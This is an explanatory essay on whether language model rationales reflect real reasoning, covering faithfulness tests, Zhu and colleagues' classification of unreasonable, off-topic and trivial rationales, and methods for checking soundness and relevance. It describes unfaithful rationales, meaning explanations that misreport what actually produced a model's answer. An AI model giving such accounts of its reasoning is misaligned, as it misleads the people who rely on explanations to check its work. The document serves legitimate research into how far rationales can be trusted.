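# Do language model rationales reflect reasoning or imitate it? Judging unreasonable, off-topic and trivial rationales

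## What a rationale is and what it could mean for one to be genuine

A rationale is free text in which a person or a language model gives reasons for an answer. Language models write rationales when a user asks for an explanation or a prompt tells them to work step by step, and many recent models write out reasoning before they answer even when no one asks. People read rationales to check an answer or to find where it went wrong. This assumes some link between the text and the process that led to the answer, but nothing in how language models work guarantees that link.

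In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected faulty rationales that were unreasonable, off-topic or trivial. They wrote that the models that produced the unreasonable ones "only mimic the form of reasoning steps". This is a claim about what happened inside the models, and they based it on reading the models' text. Whether the text alone can support that claim depends on how models produce text and on what "genuine reasoning" means.

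### Why the order of rationale and answer matters

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far, including the user's question and the model's own output, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it permanently to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

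Suppose a model is given a question *q* and produces a rationale *r* and an answer *a*. If it writes the rationale first, it draws *r* from P(*r* | *q*) and then *a* from P(*a* | *q*, *r*), so the rationale is part of the input it uses to compute the answer. If it answers first, it draws *a* from P(*a* | *q*) and then *r* from P(*r* | *q*, *a*). The rationale then comes too late to affect the answer and is instead influenced by it, because the answer is now part of the input.

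The dataset e-SNLI has many answer-first rationales. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) gave people pairs of sentences with a label (the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither) and asked them to explain the label. For "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the label is contradiction and the explanation reads, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Camburu and colleagues then trained a network to choose a label and then explain it. The network labelled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, but when they marked its explanations for those 80 by hand, only about 35% were correct. The network is tiny and old by present standards, but a correct label still doesn't guarantee a correct explanation.

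A chain of thought is a rationale that comes before the answer, so that the answer can draw on it. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write one by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one of their questions, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples in the prompt gave only answers, the model replied 27. When they included worked steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. When the researchers moved the steps to after the answer, accuracy on math word problems fell to about what it was without steps, as one would expect if an answer can draw only on text that comes before it.

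A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how an early one was trained. The model wrote 16 outputs for each question, and a simple program rewarded each output for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Training then made the better-rewarded outputs more likely. The resulting traces are long, and the model often reconsiders its work in them. In one, it squares both sides of an equation twice, arrives at a fourth-degree polynomial, breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again.

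The training procedure turns that reward into a weight for each output by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score 0 (leaving aside the format reward, which is the same for all 16). The average is 0.25, so each correct output gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the steps, so an output that reached the right answer by careful steps gets the same +1.7 as one that reached it after a page of nonsense. Over many questions, training should still favor careful steps if they lead to right answers more often.

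Reasoning traces are ordinary text. The blog post *what is reasoning* (August 2026) shows this with GPT-OSS, a model whose weights anyone can download. The model writes a marker for its analysis, then plain sentences, then another marker, then the reply. Software later splits the analysis and the reply into separate streams.

### Five questions inside one word

Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a chain of thought "emulates the thought processes of human reasoners", but that this does not answer whether the network is "reasoning", which they left open. They were writing before reasoning models existed, about models that had only seen a few examples in a prompt. Researchers still disagree about whether to call what models do "reasoning". Five narrower questions are easier to make progress on, and each has tests.

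A rationale is sound if its premises are true and its steps follow. Anyone who knows the subject can check this without access to the model. Wei and colleagues checked one model's rationales for 50 math problems it had answered correctly. Of these, 48 were sound, and in the other two the model had reached the right answer by coincidence.

One test of a rationale is whether it addresses the point that decides the answer. A reader needs the question as well as the rationale to judge this. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" implies "A person is in the park" and why "A woman is in the park" contradicts "There is no person in the park". The rationale is true in both cases, but whether it supports implication or contradiction depends on the pair of sentences.

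One test of a rationale is whether it adds anything to the question and the answer. Human rationales can fail this test too. Some of the people who wrote explanations for e-SNLI used the form "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]". Camburu and colleagues counted these as uninformative, searched for them with a program, and had 11% of the dataset rewritten.

A rationale can be genuine in the sense that the answer depends on it. A chain of thought can influence the answer, but the model can still read the question and may answer directly from that. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents these possibilities as two routes, one from prompt through chain of thought to answer and one directly from prompt to answer. Telling them apart requires changing the chain of thought. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines the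 test for short calculations as replacing the middle step with one that does not follow from the question, then checking whether the result follows from the new step or from the question. In the apple problem, one would change the first step to 23 − 20 = 5 and let the model continue. An answer of 11 would mean it used the written step, while 9 would mean it worked from the question or noticed the mistake.

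A rationale is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model made the prediction. A faithful rationale can also be a bad one. Under the instructions for judging faithfulness in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a chain of thought with a wrong intermediate conclusion can still count as faithful if the model actually made that error.

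Other papers define faithfulness differently, which makes results hard to compare. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) cites a formal account that counts sound procedure as part of faithfulness, and *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* uses a weaker definition under which a chain is faithful whenever its steps match the correct ones. Under both definitions, a rationale that accurately reported a bad inference would score low.

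An invented example shows how much the five answers can differ. A shop uses a model to sort customer messages into Billing, Delivery and Product fault. One message reads "I was charged twice for one pair of headphones", and the model correctly labels it Billing. Suppose the word "charged" triggers that label, so the model also wrongly files "My headphones will not stay charged" under Billing. Here are four rationales it might give for the first message.

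| Rationale | Sound? | To the point? | Adds anything? | Answer depends on it? | Reports what produced the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The customer paid twice for one item, and payment errors go to Billing." Written after the label. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same sentence, written before the label. When someone swaps in a sentence about a late parcel, the label becomes Delivery. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: it leaves out the word that set it off |
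| "The message contains the word 'charged', and every such message belongs in Billing." Written after the label. | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "This message is about being charged twice for headphones." Written after the label. | Yes | Only by repeating it | No | No | No |

The top two rows contain the same sentence, word for word, but the answer depends on it in only one of them, and close reading can't reveal which. The only faithful rationale of the four is the one that a supervisor at the shop would reject as bad reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in measuring faithfulness, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. That seems right about judgements based on reading, but people can still design experiments, such as sending the model the message about headphones that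 will not stay charged.

### One text, one task, one model

Evidence of this kind can support narrow or broad claims. If swapping the sentence about the double payment changes the label, that is evidence about that one text. Doing the same for 500 messages gives a rate, say 60%, which describes the model on this sorting task. The rate is not enough to predict whether the next message belongs to the 60%, and it is very weak evidence about the same model on algebra.

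Jacovi and Goldberg called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" that was unlikely to be found. They proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, either for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of input, down to single cases. Later work supports this approach. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier research finding that faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning chain, rather than being a fixed property of a model. It also describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but notes that the comparison used only one kind of misleading hint on one benchmark. Because no one can observe a model's decision process directly, every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions can differ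 across tasks and models as a result. A general claim such as "language models do not really reason in their rationales" would need consistent results across many tasks, models and tests.

### The tests in order, and what they require

The least demanding tests need only the text, while the most demanding need the model's weights, the numbers set in training. Two terms in the table are new. An answer-only baseline is the same model, or one trained on the same questions, answering without a rationale. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations, such as the answer it is about to give.

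| Test | What it bears on | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rationale against the question | Soundness, relevance | The text | The time of a reader who knows the subject |
| Score it against a sentence that merely joins question and answer | Whether it adds anything | The text and a second model for scoring | Modest computing |
| Compare with an answer-only baseline | Whether rationales help on this task | A way to switch the rationale off, and questions with known answers | Two runs per question, or two trained models |
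| Edit the rationale and let the model go on | Whether the answer depends on it | The full text, and a way to put altered text before the answer | Several runs per rationale |
| Change something in the prompt and look for it in the rationale | Whether it reports what produced the answer | Prompts, and the rationale itself | Many paired runs |
| Apply a probe while the model writes | When the model settled on its answer | The weights | Computing, training data and expertise |

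Outsiders cannot do much of this with the strongest commercial models. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of documentation for developers, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers see only a summary written by a different model. They cannot turn thinking off in Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, which rules out a simple answer-only baseline, though they can in the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at most effort levels. They also cannot start the model's reply with their own text, or edit the thinking and send it back. OpenAI likewise shows only summaries, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for no reasoning, although OpenAI's guide lists classification as a common use of that setting. Both companies bill for the hidden text, which by OpenAI's figures can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, while a label takes one or two.

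These models may work through a question in hidden text before they reply. In that case the visible reasons come after the deliberation, even if a customer asked for the reasons before the label and the reply looks like a chain of thought.

These limits affect editing tests most. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four standard ones (removing the reasoning, inserting mistakes into it, rewording it, and replacing it with filler), all of which require control over the text before the answer. Researchers therefore do much of this work on models with public weights, such as DeepSeek-R1. The scientists interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) all accepted that failures found in such models, particularly the smaller ones, may not occur in the newest commercial systems.

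## Sorting faulty rationales: unreasonable, off-topic and trivial

Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to write out reasons before answering. They expected this at least to do no harm, but on most of their tasks the model gave worse answers than a copy trained without reasons. To find out why, they read 100 of the failures and sorted the faulty rationales into types. These types are useful for judging rationales from any model, but the counts are harder to generalize because they depend on how the researchers trained the model and chose the cases.

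### The training experiment

The study covers 18 public datasets. Four contain math word problems and four contain questions on common sense or school science. The other ten contain classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, whether two sentences mean the same thing, or which of two people a blank in a sentence refers to. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote step-by-step answers for each dataset. The researchers kept only those that ended in the correct answer, until they had 20,000.

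They then trained two versions of LLaMA-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. One learned to write the rationale and then the answer, while the other, the baseline, learned to give only the answer. At test time, each version answered every question ten times, with some randomness, and its most frequent answer was used as its final answer.

Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four math datasets, including 51 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Accuracy also rose on two sets of science exam questions, but it fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. It fell by 9.2 points on QQP, where the model decides whether two Quora questions ask the same thing, and by 0.2 points on CR, a set of product reviews.

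Some of the harm came from the training settings. When the researchers searched for better ones, the performance drop on QQP shrank to 4.7 points. Rationales still hurt performance on some tasks when the researchers trained Qwen-7B or the larger LLaMA-2-13B, and when stronger models wrote the training rationales. GPT-3.5 itself also did worse on some tasks when they prompted it to reason first.

Rationales helped most on tasks where the answer-only version did badly. Zhu and colleagues print the equation for this relationship with a plus sign, but their plot shows that it should be a minus. With the sign corrected, the equation predicts that rationales help when answer-only accuracy is below about 84% and hurt when it is above that. The fit is very close, partly because a higher baseline necessarily leaves less room for a gain. They also tried using the length of a model's rationales to measure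 task difficulty. Gains were larger on tasks where untrained LLaMA-2 wrote longer rationales (a correlation of 0.71), but the length of GPT-3.5's rationales had no relation to the gain.

### Accuracy and confidence

Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. In this study, confidence was the share of the ten attempts that gave the winning answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into ten bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

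ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. A lower ECE is better. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 48 right, a gap of 0.10. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6 and it gets 22 right, a gap of 0.05. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The version trained with rationales was better calibrated than the answer-only version on 12 of the 18 tasks. On GSM8K, its ECE was 0.04, against 0.58 for the answer-only version. Across tasks, changes in calibration followed changes in accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.97:

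improvement in ECE = 0.75 × change in accuracy + 0.046

By this line, accuracy has to fall by about 6 points before calibration gets worse. That is how rationales could lower accuracy on 11 tasks and still improve calibration on 12.

This link is also partly arithmetic. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so getting more answers right lowers its ECE even if its average confidence stays the same. The finding matters to anyone who relies on a model's confidence, but it is weak evidence about whether the rationales contain reasoning.

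### Was it the content?

Training on rationales gives the model more text to compute over, changes the format of its output and adds content. To find out which of these caused the harm, Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales in three datasets with strings of meaningless numbered tokens as long as the average rationale (38 tokens for QQP). The model trained on these strings did about as well as the one trained only on answers. This rules out the format and the extra computation, at least on these three datasets, so they concluded that the content caused the harm.

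However, a rationale's content could do harm in two ways. The model might write a bad rationale at test time and follow it to a wrong answer, or training on rationales might leave it worse at learning the labels. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary training averages the error over all tokens, so a long rationale can outweigh a one-word label. Blank tokens would not do this for long, because the model soon learns to predict them perfectly and then has only the label left to learn. The blank test would therefore give the same result whichever way the content did harm.

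A rationale's content can also help in classification. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained a small model to judge whether prompts were safe. Training it to write a reason after its verdict raised its accuracy by 4.0 points, while training it to write a content-free sentence of the same length did not raise it.

In another measurement, Zhu and colleagues cut a rationale off after each token, had the model answer from there 100 times, and counted how often it reached the final answer. The probability of that answer fluctuated for most of the text and then jumped once, rather than rising gradually as they had expected. Some of the fluctuation is probably noise, because with 100 attempts the count can easily be off by 5 or more.

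A rationale can contain reasoning even if the probability jumps only once, because many classification questions depend on a single comparison and the probability should jump where that comparison appears. If it jumps only where the conclusion is stated, the earlier text probably had little effect on the answer.

### One hundred failures

For the sorting, Zhu and colleagues collected 100 cases that the version trained with rationales got wrong and the answer-only version got right.

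| Type | What is wrong with the rationale | Cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable | It is logically wrong or contradicts the question | 57 | 47–66% |
| Trivial | It only repeats the question | 23 | 16–32% |
| Off-topic | It makes sense but misses the point on which the answer turns | 18 | 12–27% |
| Contradictory conclusion | It supports a different answer from the one the model gives | 2 | 1–7% |

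The intervals are calculated as if the 100 cases were a random draw from all such failures. Unreasonable rationales are clearly the most common type, but it is uncertain whether trivial ones really outnumber off-topic ones. The intervals also do not account for disagreement between readers, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how many people sorted the cases or how often they agreed. The model wrote ten rationales for every question, and they do not say which one they read for each case.

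They give one example of each type. The unreasonable one comes from Winogrande, a dataset of sentences with a blank to fill. In this sentence, Jeffrey watches TV later into the night than Hunter because "_ wakes up late", and the model has to fill in the name. The sensible answer is Jeffrey, since someone who sleeps in can stay up. The model answered Hunter, explaining that Jeffrey stays up because "the other person wakes up late". The explanation is backwards, although the answer follows from it.

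The off-topic example is a news item about Sun Microsystems, a computer company that had postponed its September 2004 user conference. The model wrote that the item was about the company's decisions on its conferences and chose Business, but the dataset's label is Science/Technology. Zhu and colleagues say the rationale focuses on certain words and ignores the topic, but Business seems easy to defend. Webster (2004), in *developerWorks*, described the conference at the time as "firmly rooted in Sun's commercial interests". If the dataset's label had been Business, the same rationale would have looked fine.

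The trivial example comes from TREC, a dataset of short factual questions. For "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?", the model wrote that the question was about the position Willie Davis played in baseball, and chose Entity. The dataset's label is Human being, presumably because a baseball position counts as a person's title. Li and Roth designed the categories in *Learning Question Classifiers* (2002) for systems that look up answers, so each label describes the kind of answer a question calls for. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "trec"* lists "Title of a person" under Human being and sports under Entity. In Hugging Face's *TREC QC*, a table of labeled examples, "What is the oldest profession?" has the title label.

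Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which "topic" each question was about, but their prompt did not explain that the labels describe the answer. A model trained only on labels can learn such a convention from thousands of examples. One that must first write a reason may also need to put the convention into words, which the rationales it learned from may never have done. Some questions have no clear label even under the convention. Li and Roth warned that the boundaries between classes are not completely clear, and their annotators gave each question a single label according to their own understanding.

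The Willie Davis rationale repeats the question, so it is trivial whichever label is right. The Sun rationale, however, is off-topic only if the dataset's label is right.

In the last example, also from Winogrande, Adam is law-abiding and Joseph is a crook, so it is surprising that "_" has a restraining order against him. The model wrote that the law-abiding man is the one with the order, but answered Joseph. Zhu and colleagues did not investigate such cases further because they were rare and might be accidental. They are still informative because the answer contradicts the rationale. That is hard to explain if the model based its answer on the rationale, unless it lost track of which man was law-abiding.

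### A sorting procedure

Zhu and colleagues define the types but give no rules for telling them apart, and many rationales fit more than one. Asking a fixed series of questions settles most of these cases.

Before reading the rationale, the sorter should write down what the answer depends on and hide the model's answer. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) plans a similar precaution against hindsight, in which annotators read the reasoning with the answer masked and only then judge whether the answer follows from it. Two annotators work independently, and a third settles disagreements.

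The invented examples below are for the message "My headphones will not stay charged", which the shop's model wrongly files under Billing instead of Product fault. The correct category depends on what is wrong with the headphones.

| Step | Question | If yes | Example of a rationale for "Billing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the rationale support a different answer from the one the model gave? | Contradictory conclusion | "The battery no longer holds power, which is a fault in the product." |
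| 2 | If you cross out everything that repeats the question or states the answer, is nothing left? | Trivial | "This message is about headphones that will not stay charged, so it is about billing." |
| 3 | Does the answer rest on a false premise, a misreading or a step that does not follow? | Unreasonable | "The shop did not charge the customer properly, and charges are a billing matter." |
| 4 | Does the rationale leave out the point on which the answer turns? | Off-topic | "The customer is unhappy with a purchase, and unhappy customers often ask for their money back." |

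If the answer to all four questions is no, the rationale has none of these faults. If the model's answer still counts as wrong, the label needs checking.

The order of the steps matters because if step 3 came first, almost every rationale would be labeled unreasonable. A rationale that argues for one answer and then gives another contains a step that does not follow, and so does a trivial rationale for a wrong answer. Step 4 comes last because the sorter has to check that a rationale makes sense in itself before labeling it off-topic.

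The procedure gives the same label as Zhu and colleagues for three of the four printed examples. The exception is Jeffrey and Hunter. The printed part of that rationale only repeats the original sentence with "the other person" in the blank, so nothing is left after crossing out the question and the answer, and the procedure labels it trivial. The unprinted part may have contained an argument. Even so, asking the questions in a different order could move a fair number of cases between the 57 and the 23.

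Some borderline cases need their own rules:

- **Several faults.** Choose the fault whose correction would change the answer. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) similarly gives each wrong response one label, for the most critical mistake that led to the wrong answer. Ignore a mistake that the model corrects before it answers.
- **A missed condition**, such as "except" or "not". If the rationale contradicts the condition, it is unreasonable. If it never takes the condition into account, it is off-topic.
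- **A rationale that repeats part of a long text.** Picking the deciding sentence out of a page-long complaint is a contribution, so the rationale is not trivial. In a one-line question there is usually nothing to pick out.
- **A rationale that supports no answer at all.** This is not a contradictory conclusion, so go on to step 2. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) uses a category called "inconsistency" that covers reasoning for another answer as well as reasoning for none. In Zhu and colleagues' data, such a category could swallow the trivial cases and hide the two contradictions.
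- **A disputed label.** If two informed readers who have not seen the official label choose different ones, set the case aside. The Sun item would probably go here.

The sorter should also judge rationales for correct answers, mixed in with the rest, without knowing which answers were correct. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) uses the category "lucky guess" for correct answers with wrong or irrelevant reasoning. Zhu and colleagues looked only at failures, which limits what they can say about imitation.

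### Do unreasonable rationales show imitation?

Zhu and colleagues' remark about mimicry refers to the unreasonable cases. If it means only that the text looks like an argument but is not a valid one, it is true by definition. The stronger claim, that the model was not reasoning when it produced the answer, needs evidence beyond the text, since people who reason badly also write bad arguments.

The blank-rationale test makes it harder to defend the stronger claim that rationales don't affect the model's answers. If that were true, replacing them with blanks should have changed accuracy little, but it restored the lost accuracy. The model may have been using bad rationales to reach wrong answers. Alternatively, training on rationales may have made it worse at predicting the labels, in which case the rationales themselves might still not affect its answers. Editing the rationales at test time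 could distinguish between these explanations.

Shi and colleagues reached a different diagnosis in a similar study. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Chinese datasets and also picked out cases that it got wrong when it reasoned first but right when it answered directly. They took 200 cases from a task on identifying a writer's stance and 200 from a reading-comprehension task that needs common sense. Annotators sorted the errors into four types: misunderstanding the meaning of the text, faulty logic, misuse of context, and misreading of grammar. Most errors were misunderstandings of meaning, and Shi and colleagues found the reasoning was otherwise logically consistent.

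In one of their examples, a man says he finishes work at 4:30 on Thursdays and at 5:00 on other days, but isn't sure about weekend overtime. The question is when he finishes on Saturdays, and the correct answer is that this is uncertain. The model reasoned that he was unsure only about overtime, that without overtime Saturday was like the other days, and that he therefore finished at 5:00. Zhu and colleagues' scheme would probably class this as unreasonable, but it looks more like consistent reasoning from a misreading than empty imitation. The scheme groups misreadings with bad inferences, and the remark about mimicry doesn't fit misreadings well.

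The best argument for the remark is that the model apparently had good examples to learn from. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, judge 360 of the training rationales, 20 from each dataset. It marked 359 as helpful for reaching the correct answer, and a person overruled its verdict on the remaining one. If the model learned from good rationales and then wrote bad ones in the same style, it may have learned the wording better than the inference.

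However, "helpful" is an easy standard to meet when the judge can see the correct answer. In the overruled case, a reviewer found one program so easy that they had "no use" for another that came with it. The training rationale described this as a negative experience, which matched the dataset's label. GPT-4o's objection that the second program might have been unnecessary seems fair.

Keeping only rationales that led to the correct answer was a loose filter, because GPT-3.5 had up to ten tries at each question. Random guessing would get at least one correct answer in ten tries 99.9% of the time on a question with two options, and 84% of the time on a question with six, as in TREC. GPT-3.5 surely did better than guessing, but some bad arguments for correct answers probably got through, and a model trained on them would learn to write more of them.

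The biggest gap is that Zhu and colleagues' figures don't include how many correct answers have unreasonable rationales, so they fit two very different cases. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and 57% of its 200 wrong answers, or 114, have unreasonable rationales. If 2% of its correct answers also have one, that adds 16, and 88% of unreasonable rationales come with a wrong answer, as one would expect if the model relied on them. If 30% of its correct answers have one, that adds 240, and 68% of unreasonable rationales come with a correct answer, so the model must often be getting its answers some other way.

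Wei and colleagues checked the rationales behind correct math answers and found almost all of them sound, which is closer to the 2% case. But a wrong step in a math problem usually produces a wrong number, whereas a bad argument about a two-option question still has a good chance of reaching the right label.

Zhu and colleagues also did not sort the reverse cases, where the version trained with rationales was right and the answer-only version was wrong. On the CR product reviews, where accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, there must have been nearly as many reverse cases. If the rationales in those cases were unreasonable just as often, the 57% would do little to explain why the model failed.

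The 100 rationales came from a small model that is now more than three years old. Zhu and colleagues repeated the accuracy comparison with other models, but not the sorting. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, reasoning before answering lowered trained models' accuracy by 11.5 points at half a billion parameters and by 3.7 points at 32 billion. The mix of faults may well change with size too, so the 57% is not a reliable estimate for current models.

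## Checking whether a rationale is sound and to the point

A careful reader can check whether a rationale is sound and relevant. In Zhu and colleagues' sample of failures, 57% of the rationales were not sound enough and 18% were not relevant enough.

### Marking the steps

A reader can check soundness by splitting the rationale into steps, writing next to each one what it rests on, and marking any fault. Creswell and Shanahan (2022) give a helpful definition in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*. They treat a step as a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is the set of statements the step uses and i is the conclusion it draws. A chain of steps is connected if every statement in every s comes from either the question's context or the conclusion of an earlier step. A connected chain is valid if each i follows from its s.

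A valid chain can still start from something untrue. Rationales for classification also tend to draw on background knowledge that appears nowhere in the question, so the reader has to judge those premises as well. That leaves four faults to look for:

- a false premise, meaning a statement that is untrue or contradicts the question
- a step that does not follow from the statements it uses
- a missing step, where the conclusion follows only with help from something left out
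- a conclusion at odds with the steps, which support a different answer

Wei and colleagues print a model's answer to the following word problem, and checking that answer is good practice. Jill earns $20 an hour as a teacher and $30 an hour as a cheerleading coach. She works 50 weeks a year, teaching for 35 hours a week and coaching for 15. What is her annual salary?

| What the model wrote | What it rests on | Mark |
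|---|---|---|
| 50 × 35 = 1,750 hours as a teacher | Weeks and weekly hours | Sound |
| 15 × 30 = 450 hours as a coach | Weekly hours and hourly pay | Does not follow: hours times pay is not a number of hours |
| 1,750 + 450 = 2,200 hours in all | The two lines above | Follows, but from a wrong number |
| 20 × 1,750 + 30 × 450 = $36,500 | Pay and hours | Does not follow: the sum is $48,500 |
| The answer is $36,500 | The line above | Agrees with the steps |

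The right answer is $57,500. Correcting only the final sum would give $48,500, so both faults matter.

Readers need to agree in advance how to treat a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts it as wrong, which would fail four of the five lines above. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) records only the first false step, which here is the second line. *Hard2Verify* also fails a claim that lacks enough support, while *The Answer Is Not the Argument* lets it pass if it is plausible. In long chains, the latter does not penalize a model for trying an approach and dropping it, but it counts any false claim the model makes along the way.

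A general claim is often easiest to test on a small case. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an olympiad problem. A model claimed that every root of rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0 except r = 1 has absolute value below 1. For k = 2, the left side factors into (r − 1)(r + 2), so −2 is a root and the claim is false. The rest of the model's argument depended on this claim.

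### Naming the strongest rival

Relevance is harder to judge from the rationale alone, because a true sentence about the question can easily be mistaken for a reason. It helps to name the strongest rival answer and check whether the rationale gives any reason to prefer the chosen answer to it.

Suppose a model sorts news items into Politics, Sport, Business and Weather. One item reads, "The city council voted on Tuesday to spend $40 million on a new stadium for the local football club." The model chooses Politics, and the strongest alternative is Sport. The rationale "The item is about a new football stadium and how much it will cost" is true but off-topic, because it would work at least as well if it ended with "so the topic is Sport". A better rationale would be "The item reports how elected officials voted to spend public money, and it mentions no match, player or result", which would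 sound odd with that ending.

With some labeled items to hand, a reader can put rough numbers on this. The counts below are invented.

| Fact in the rationale | Per 100 Politics items | Per 100 Sport items | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public body voted | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| The item names a sum of money | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| The item names a football club | 3 | 60 | 0.05 |

A ratio well above 1 favors Politics. The sum of money makes no difference, and the football club is evidence for the rival category. The choice of rival matters because almost any sentence about this item would favor Politics over Weather. The verdict also depends on how the scheme defines its categories, as with the Sun Microsystems item.

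A rationale can pass this test and still be unsound. "Councils only ever vote on political matters, never on sport" favors Politics but is false. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduced *DeltaBench*, a set of 1,236 long chains of thought. Similarly, its annotators judged each section of a chain separately for correctness and for whether it helped toward the right answer.

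Some rationales are not to the point because they include nearly everything. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, asked four models to pick out the words in short movie reviews that justified the label. With no limit on the number of words, the models returned about 80% of them, where people had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle then set a limit and measured agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On English reviews, three of the four models scored between 0.53 and 0.60. On long news articles that might contain signs of forced labor, scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, depending on the model and the sign. People and models seem to agree much less about which words matter when the text is long and the category is technical.

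### Early hand counts

Besides checking 50 right answers, Wei and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers to grade-school math problems from the same model, LaMDA 137B, to see what it would take to repair each chain. A calculator alone would have fixed 8%, replacing a wrong number in an equation 16%, and adding one missing step 22%. The other 54% needed substantial rewriting, almost always because the model had misunderstood the question. Eight of those 27 chains also contained statements that contradicted basic facts about the world or did not follow from earlier statements.

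Nearly half of the failures therefore needed only one repair to be correct, which looks more like flawed reasoning than imitation. These shares are rough, though. Giving the model a calculator raised its accuracy by about 3 points, which means it fixed only about 4% of the failures.

Wei and colleagues' count of lucky right answers also depends on the reader. The main text gives two, but the appendix gives only one. In the appendix case, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many are left. The model works out that each third is 12 and answers 12. This could be luck, or the model could have left out the subtraction. They warn that wrong reasoning led to right answers much more often in multiple-choice and yes-or-no tasks, which matters for anyone checking classifications.

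Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, distinguished two properties of explanations. An explanation is factual if it agrees with the text the model was given, and consistent if it supports the model's answer. They tested 250 examples from each of three datasets. The results below are for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model.

| Dataset | Written first | Answers correct | Explanations factual | Explanations consistent |
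|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts about people | Explanation | 58% | 73% | 65% |
| Invented facts about people | Answer | 55% | 52% | 95% |
| Questions on paragraphs with decoys | Explanation | 62% | 80% | 91% |
| Questions on paragraphs with decoys | Answer | 54% | 69% | 82% |
| e-SNLI | Answer | 62% | Not scored | 99% |

On e-SNLI, almost every explanation supported its label, although 38% of the labels were wrong. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. Factuality was a better guide, because when the model answered before explaining on the invented facts, whether the explanation was factual matched whether the answer was right in about 90% of cases. Ye and Durrett raised accuracy from 52% to 75% by taking the first of the model's top five answers that had a factual explanation.

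On the invented facts, all four models tested wrote more consistent but less factual explanations when they answered before explaining. This makes sense, because a model that has already given a wrong answer can often support it only by getting the facts wrong. The pattern did not hold for consistency on the paragraphs with decoys.

A model can also invent premises because it lacks the information it needs. In *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained small models on only the text of school science questions, many of which came with pictures. In a random sample of 50 errors, 56% had rationales with invented content. One question asked whether two magnets in a picture would attract or repel each other. The model wrote that the two south poles were closest, so the magnets would repel, but in the picture a north pole faced a south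 pole.
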